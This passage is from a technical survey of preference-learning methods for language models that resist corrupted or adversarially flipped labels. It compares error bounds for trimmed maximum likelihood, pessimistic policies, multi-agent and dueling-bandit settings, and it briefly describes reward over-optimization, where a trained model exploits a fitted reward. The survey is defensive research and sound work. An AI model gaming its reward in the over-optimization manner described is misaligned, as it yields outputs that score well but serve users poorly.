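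The proof is short. On honest data, the average push on the coefficients at the true reward is zero, apart from chance. Changing one label changes that comparison's push by at most 1, so changing a share ε of the labels changes the average push by at most ε. The loss curves upwards at a rate of at least κξ in every direction, where κ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the gaps that the model can express. The coefficients therefore move by at most an amount of order

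ε / (κξ).

For a single pair with a true share of 95%, κξ is 0.95 × 0.05, and the error bound under 5% contamination is 1.05. The worst attack lowers the share to 90%, which produces an actual error of 0.75.

This rate is slightly better than the ε log(1/ε) that Awasthi and colleagues proved for trimming, and achieving it requires no robust estimator. So if trimming or redescending losses handle label errors better than maximum likelihood does, the advantage must come from smaller constants or from errors milder than the worst case. The same argument covers corrupted features if the developer discards every comparison whose feature difference is longer than 1, because a corrupted record can then change the average push only slightly more than a corrupted label can.

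The constants are large, however. Zhou and colleagues note that ξ can't exceed 1/d when there are d features and the feature vector's length is at most 1. With 4,096 features, 0.1% contamination gives a bound of at least 4, even before dividing by κ. The factor 1/κ also appears in robust DPO's bound and in nearly all theoretical results on learning rewards from preferences. It grows exponentially with the range of rewards because the logistic curve flattens exponentially. It is about 100 if reward gaps can reach 4.6 and about 22,000 if they can reach 10.

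### From reward error to policy error

Errors in a fitted reward matter more when the reward is used to choose outputs. Suppose a model can give 101 answers to a prompt. One resembles many recorded answers, and its fitted reward equals its true reward of 1. The other 100 have a true reward of zero but resemble few recorded answers, so their fitted rewards contain independent random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of these 100 errors is typically about 2.5, so a policy that picks the answer with the highest fitted reward will almost always pick one whose true reward is zero.

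The same thing happens in training, where researchers call it over-optimization. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Gao and colleagues trained a language model against a fitted reward. The fitted reward kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then fell.

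Pessimism is the usual remedy in theoretical work. The developer builds a confidence set of reward functions that the data don't rule out, then scores each policy by the lowest reward that any function in the set gives it. In the example, subtracting three standard deviations from the estimated rewards of the uncertain answers lowers the highest to about −0.5, so the policy picks the answer worth 1.

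If the confidence set contains the true reward, pessimism limits how far the chosen policy can fall short of a target policy, such as the best one. The chosen policy's true reward is at least its pessimistic score, which is at least as high as the target's pessimistic score because the developer chose the policy with the highest one. The shortfall is therefore at most the difference between the target's true reward and its pessimistic score. This bound depends only on uncertainty about the target's outputs, so the data need not cover bad outputs. A guarantee for a policy that simply maximises the fitted reward requires accurate rewards for everything that policy might produce.

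Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so these proofs measure every policy against a reference policy. The relative condition number, ρ, measures how well the data cover the target policy. Each direction in feature space has a ratio, which is the mean squared difference between the target's outputs and the reference outputs divided by the mean squared difference between the two outputs in a recorded pair. ρ is the largest of these ratios. If the target's outputs differ from the reference outputs by 0.5 in some direction and the outputs within recorded pairs differ by only 0.01, ρ is at least (0.5/0.01)² = 2,500.

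For a pessimistic policy trained on corrupted labels, Zhou and colleagues bound the loss by an amount of order

√(dρ) × (√ε + √(d/n)) / κ,

where n is the number of comparisons. The second term goes to zero as n grows and the first does not. DPO has no confidence set, so their bound for it replaces ρ with its largest value over all the policies that the model can express, which may be far higher. They cite a proof by Song and colleagues that standard DPO does need such broad coverage.

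Pessimism guards against missing data more easily than against false data. In the medical example there may be thousands of medical labels, so an ordinary confidence interval would be narrow and centred on a gap of zero. But the confidence set has to be wide enough to include gaps of both 1.10 and −1.10, so the developer has to know how much contamination to allow for.

Even then, the lowest loss a policy can guarantee on medical prompts is 0.55, which it achieves by choosing at random between cautious and confident answers. If 2% of users' prompts are medical, as in the data, the average loss is 0.011, or 2.2ε. It rises to 0.11 if 20% are medical.

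The unavoidable policy loss in this example is proportional to ε, while the upper bound without uniform coverage is proportional to √ε. The published results leave the same gap. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies learners that observe rewards directly, and concludes that contamination causes some loss that unlimited data can't remove. Zhou and colleagues cite its lower bound of order dε and argue that the bound also applies to preferences, because learning from preferences is at least as hard as learning from rewards. They conjecture that the rate ε/ξ is the best possible under uniform coverage. Nobody in this literature has shown that √ε is necessary without uniform coverage.

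### A robust reward and a pessimistic policy

Mandal and colleagues first published their method in 2024 and revised the paper in July 2026. It handles corrupted features as well as corrupted labels. Annotators compare two trajectories of H steps each, and both the rewards and the probabilities of the next state are linear in d known features. A chatbot's whole answer could count as one step, or each token could. The method has three stages:

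1. Fit the reward coefficients by filtering the features and trimming the labels, as described earlier.
2. Build a confidence set of all reward functions whose average log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of the fitted one. With unlimited data, ζ = 6εH√d.
3. Search the set for the least favourable reward function, and train the policy on it with an existing reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates corrupted data.

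Under uniform coverage, the developer can skip the confidence set and train the policy directly on the fitted reward. The table shows how the bound on the policy's loss depends on contamination under each coverage assumption.

| Coverage assumption | Dependence on ε | Reduction in the bound when ε falls from 1% to 0.01% | Runs of the reinforcement learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | Nearly ε | About 47 times | 1 |
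| Bounded relative condition number | ε^(1/4) | 3.2 times | Of order H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ |
| Bounded generalized coverage ratio | √ε | 10 times | Of order 1/ε |

The first rate is only nearly linear because ε is multiplied by exp(√log(1/(2δε))), where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With δ = 5%, this factor is 14 at 1% contamination and 30 at 0.01%.

The fourth root comes from the search for the least favourable reward function. The reinforcement learning algorithm returns a policy and an estimate of its value, and that estimate has an error of order √ε. The search estimates how the value changes with the reward coefficients by perturbing them at random and comparing the resulting values. This amplifies the error in the values, and the final bound depends on the square root of the original error.

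Mandal and colleagues avoid the extra root with a new algorithm that also returns the average features of the policy's trajectories. Each average is the rate at which the policy's value changes with the corresponding coefficient, so the search no longer has to estimate these rates from noisy differences. The algorithm requires a bounded generalized coverage ratio, meaning that the target policy's average features must not depend heavily on directions that the data barely cover. The reward fit still requires a bounded relative condition number, so the better rate needs both assumptions.

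Uniform coverage gives the best rate but is very demanding. The theorem requires ξ to be at least 5ε. In a one-step problem where the feature vector has 4,096 entries and length at most 1, this requirement limits contamination to about 0.02%.

The confidence set can also be too wide to be useful. With one step, 4,096 features and 1% contamination, ζ is 3.84. Suppose every recorded pair splits 90–10 and the fitted gaps are all 2.20, for an average loss of 0.33. Reversing every gap raises the average loss by 1.76, to 2.08. That increase is well below ζ, so the set contains both the fitted reward function and its opposite. No policy is then guaranteed to improve on the reference policy, so the pessimistic choice is to keep the reference policy.

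The constant is also disputed. Zhou and colleagues report that the 2024 version of the paper omitted the factor 1/κ because of an error in the proof. The 2026 version includes a factor of exp(2L), where L bounds the norm of a trajectory's feature vector. But the slope of the logistic curve depends on the reward gap, which depends on the coefficients as well as the features. The new constant therefore appears to require a coefficient vector with a small norm, whereas the stated assumptions allow a norm of up to √d at each step.

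The guarantees assume fixed features, so they don't cover a network still in training. They also require the developer to know ε, or an upper limit on it, because ε sets both the number of comparisons to trim and the width of the confidence set. The amount of computation is a further obstacle for the fourth-root result. With one step, ten features and 1% contamination, the method would run the reinforcement learning algorithm about 100 billion times, ignoring constants. If only labels can be corrupt, the analysis by Zhou and colleagues gives the better √ε rate with ordinary maximum likelihood and one confidence set.

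### Several agents with different preferences

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to k agents acting in the same environment, such as self-driving cars at a junction. Each comparison of two trajectories has k labels, one for each agent's preference, and an adversary may alter a share ε of the records.

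With several agents there may be no policy that is best for everyone, so the goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The Nash gap is the sum of what each agent could gain by such a change, and is zero at an equilibrium. Data that cover only the equilibrium aren't enough to verify it, because the learner also has to know what each deviation would earn. If the equilibrium is for one car to yield and the other to go first, the data need examples of each car deviating while the other keeps to its role, but not of both deviating at once. Nika and colleagues call this unilateral coverage.

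They prove that the Nash gap is nearly proportional to kε under uniform coverage and to k√ε under unilateral coverage, so the dependence on ε matches the best single-agent rates. Both procedures are computationally intractable. The one for uniform coverage, for example, estimates the gap of every possible joint policy. Their tractable version instead looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random device recommends actions to all agents and no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. The rate is still k√ε, and the running time is quasi-polynomial, somewhat worse than polynomial.

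The new difficulty in the proof is finding the least favourable rewards, because the single-agent technique has no counterpart for games. Nika and colleagues instead approximate the search direction by the difference in average features between the two policies that generated the data. Their printed rates have no factor for the range of the rewards. That factor is presumably missing here too, because the rates depend on the same trimmed logistic fit.

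### Privacy noise before or after an attack

In randomised response, annotators protect their privacy by deliberately flipping their labels at a known rate. This makes an attack more harmful if the attacker acts after the flips. Suppose the flip rate e is 25%, the true share preferring A is 90%, and an attacker can change 5% of the labels.

| Order | Share for A after each stage | Estimated true share | Estimated gap |
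|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, then random flips | 85%, then 67.5% | 85% | 1.73 |
| Random flips, then attack | 70%, then 65% | 80% | 1.39 |

The analyst corrects for the random flips by dividing the observed margin by 1 − 2e, where e is the flip rate. If the attack came before the flips, they weakened it by the same factor, so the correction restores it to its original size. If the attack came after the flips, the correction doubles it at a flip rate of 25%. At a flip rate of 40%, the correction would multiply the attack by five, and the estimated share would fall from 90% to 65%.

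Zhou and colleagues prove this for rewards with many features. The corruption term in their bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e) when the attack comes after the flips. They believe this factor is unavoidable under uniform coverage, but suspect that its square root might be enough without such coverage. An attack comes before the flips when a dishonest annotator uses the developer's randomising software, and after them when the annotator bypasses the software or an intruder edits the stored labels.

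The same analysis applies to robust DPO when there is no attacker, and it improves the policy bound from order n^(−1/4) in Chowdhury and colleagues' paper to order n^(−1/2). Cutting the bound to a tenth then takes 100 times as much data instead of 10,000 times.

They also ran a small experiment with GPT-2-large and 1,697 synthetic comparisons of financial advice. With 10% of labels corrupted and a flip rate of 27%, the model's win rate was 69.6% when the corruption came before the flips and 65.4% when it came after. At a flip rate of 38%, the win rates were 64.4% and 58.6%. Only the difference at the 38% flip rate is clearly larger than the variation across the five runs. The researchers corrupted labels at random rather than adversarially, so the order mattered only because it changed the total share of wrong labels, from about 31% to 34% at the lower flip rate and from 40% to 44% at the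 higher one.

### When the learner chooses the comparisons

The coverage assumptions matter because the developer has to work with a fixed dataset. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner instead chooses two outputs each round, sees a label and uses it to choose the next pair, so it can collect data where it is uncertain. The usual performance measure is regret, which adds up how far both chosen outputs fall short of the best one over T rounds.

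In the version that Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study, an adversary sees the chosen pair and the honest label, and may flip up to C labels in total. Their algorithm fits the reward by weighted maximum likelihood. It gives less weight to a pair whose features differ in a direction that earlier comparisons have hardly covered, because a single false label there could move the estimate a long way. The weight depends on the features and not on the label, so it needs no correction for Fisher consistency. If the learner knows C, the regret is at most of order

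(d√T + dC) / κ.

With ten features and a million rounds, the terms in the numerator are 10,000 and 10C, so the bound doubles when the adversary flips 1,000 labels, or 0.1% of them. If the adversary flips a constant share of the labels, C grows in proportion to T and the average regret per round never reaches zero.

Di and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no algorithm can do substantially better in general. Their proof uses an artificial preference curve that is equally flat everywhere. The logistic curve is steep near a tie, where a good learner makes most of its comparisons, and for this curve a refined algorithm removes 1/κ from the term that grows with √T. However, 1/κ remains in the corruption term, because the adversary can wait for a lopsided pair and flip its label. 1/κ is 57 if gaps can reach 4 and 405 if they can reach 6.

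When C is unknown, the learner has to choose a number of flips to tolerate, and the guarantee no longer holds if the adversary exceeds it. Some such limit is unavoidable. Di and colleagues cite *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022), which studies learners that observe rewards, as in online advertising with fraudulent clicks. It proves that an algorithm with nearly optimal regret on clean data can't also keep its average regret shrinking to zero once the number of corrupted rounds exceeds order √T.

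### Robustness to a different future

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) assumes the training data are uncontaminated and aims for good performance on the worst distribution within some distance of them. This suits a developer who expects future users to ask different questions, but it can make bad labels more influential.

One version of DRO minimises the average loss over the 20% of comparisons that the model fits worst. In the pair with 90 votes for A and 10 for B, any reward gap in favour of A makes the ten votes for B the worst-fitting, and ten votes for A fill the rest of the 20%. The method therefore fits an even split and returns a gap of zero. Trimming instead deletes votes for B first. If the ten votes for B were flipped labels, DRO would give them half the total weight.

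The loss printed in Dr. DPO gives less weight to labels that fit poorly, so it behaves more like trimming than like the distributionally robust optimization it is named after.

Wang and colleagues apply DRO to the fitted rewards instead of the labels. They assume that, summed over all possible answers to a prompt, the true rewards differ from the fitted ones by at most D. Suppose there are two possible answers, A with a fitted reward of 1 and B with a fitted reward of 0, and D is 2. Standard DRO chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward. In the worst case, the entire error lowers the reward of whichever answer the policy gives more often, so the chosen policy gives each answer half the time, despite the evidence that A is better.

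Their alternative minimises regret, which is how much less reward the policy earns than the best policy would under the same altered rewards. It chooses A 75% of the time. In their language-model experiment, the highest score from a separate reward model was 1.43 with the regret version and 0.79 with standard DRO, compared with 1.20 and 1.27 for two ordinary training methods, PPO and GRPO. Guarding against every plausible reward function thus did worse than ignoring the uncertainty, and the wide confidence sets that contamination requires may cause the same problem. Neither version can detect false labels, because both start from a reward already fitted to them.

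"Robust" can also mean robust to a wrong preference model. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* presents a method for cases where people's honest choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Its guarantees concern the variance of the estimates and the regret of the policy when the preference model is wrong, and do not cover contaminated records.

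### The guarantees compared

In the table, n is the number of comparisons and d is the number of features. The rates omit constant factors, logarithmic factors and 1/κ, which can be the largest factor in the bound.

| Corruption model | Estimator | Rate | Main assumptions | Does the error vanish with more data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips at a known rate e | Robust DPO, as Zhou and colleagues analyse it | Policy loss √(d/n) / (1 − 2e) | Linear features; coverage of all policies | Yes |
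| Sparse shifts in k comparisons | Maximum likelihood with bounded rewards (R3M's theorem) | Squared reward error (k + number of rewards) / n | Bounded shifts | Yes, if k grows more slowly than n |
| Strong contamination of labels | Trimmed maximum likelihood (Awasthi and colleagues) | Coefficient error ε log(1/ε) | Features without heavy tails; small, known ε | No |
| Strong contamination of labels | Maximum likelihood (Zhou and colleagues) | Policy loss ε/ξ | Uniform coverage; bounded features | No |
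| Strong contamination of labels | Maximum likelihood and a pessimistic policy (Zhou and colleagues) | Policy loss √(dρε) | Bounded relative condition number; known ε | No |
| Strong contamination of labels and features | Filtering, trimming and robust reinforcement learning (Mandal and colleagues) | Policy loss nearly ε/ξ | Uniform coverage; known ε | No |
| Strong contamination of labels and features | The same, with a pessimistic policy (Mandal and colleagues) | Policy loss ε^(1/4), or √ε with the new algorithm | Bounded relative condition number; for √ε, also a bounded generalized coverage ratio; known ε | No |
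| Strong contamination, k agents | Trimming and a search for an equilibrium (Nika and colleagues) | Equilibrium gap nearly kε, or k√ε | Uniform coverage, or unilateral coverage for k√ε; known ε | No |
| Up to C flips in T rounds | Maximum likelihood weighted by uncertainty (Di and colleagues) | Average regret d/√T + dC/T | The learner chooses the pairs; known limit on C | Yes, if C grows more slowly than T |
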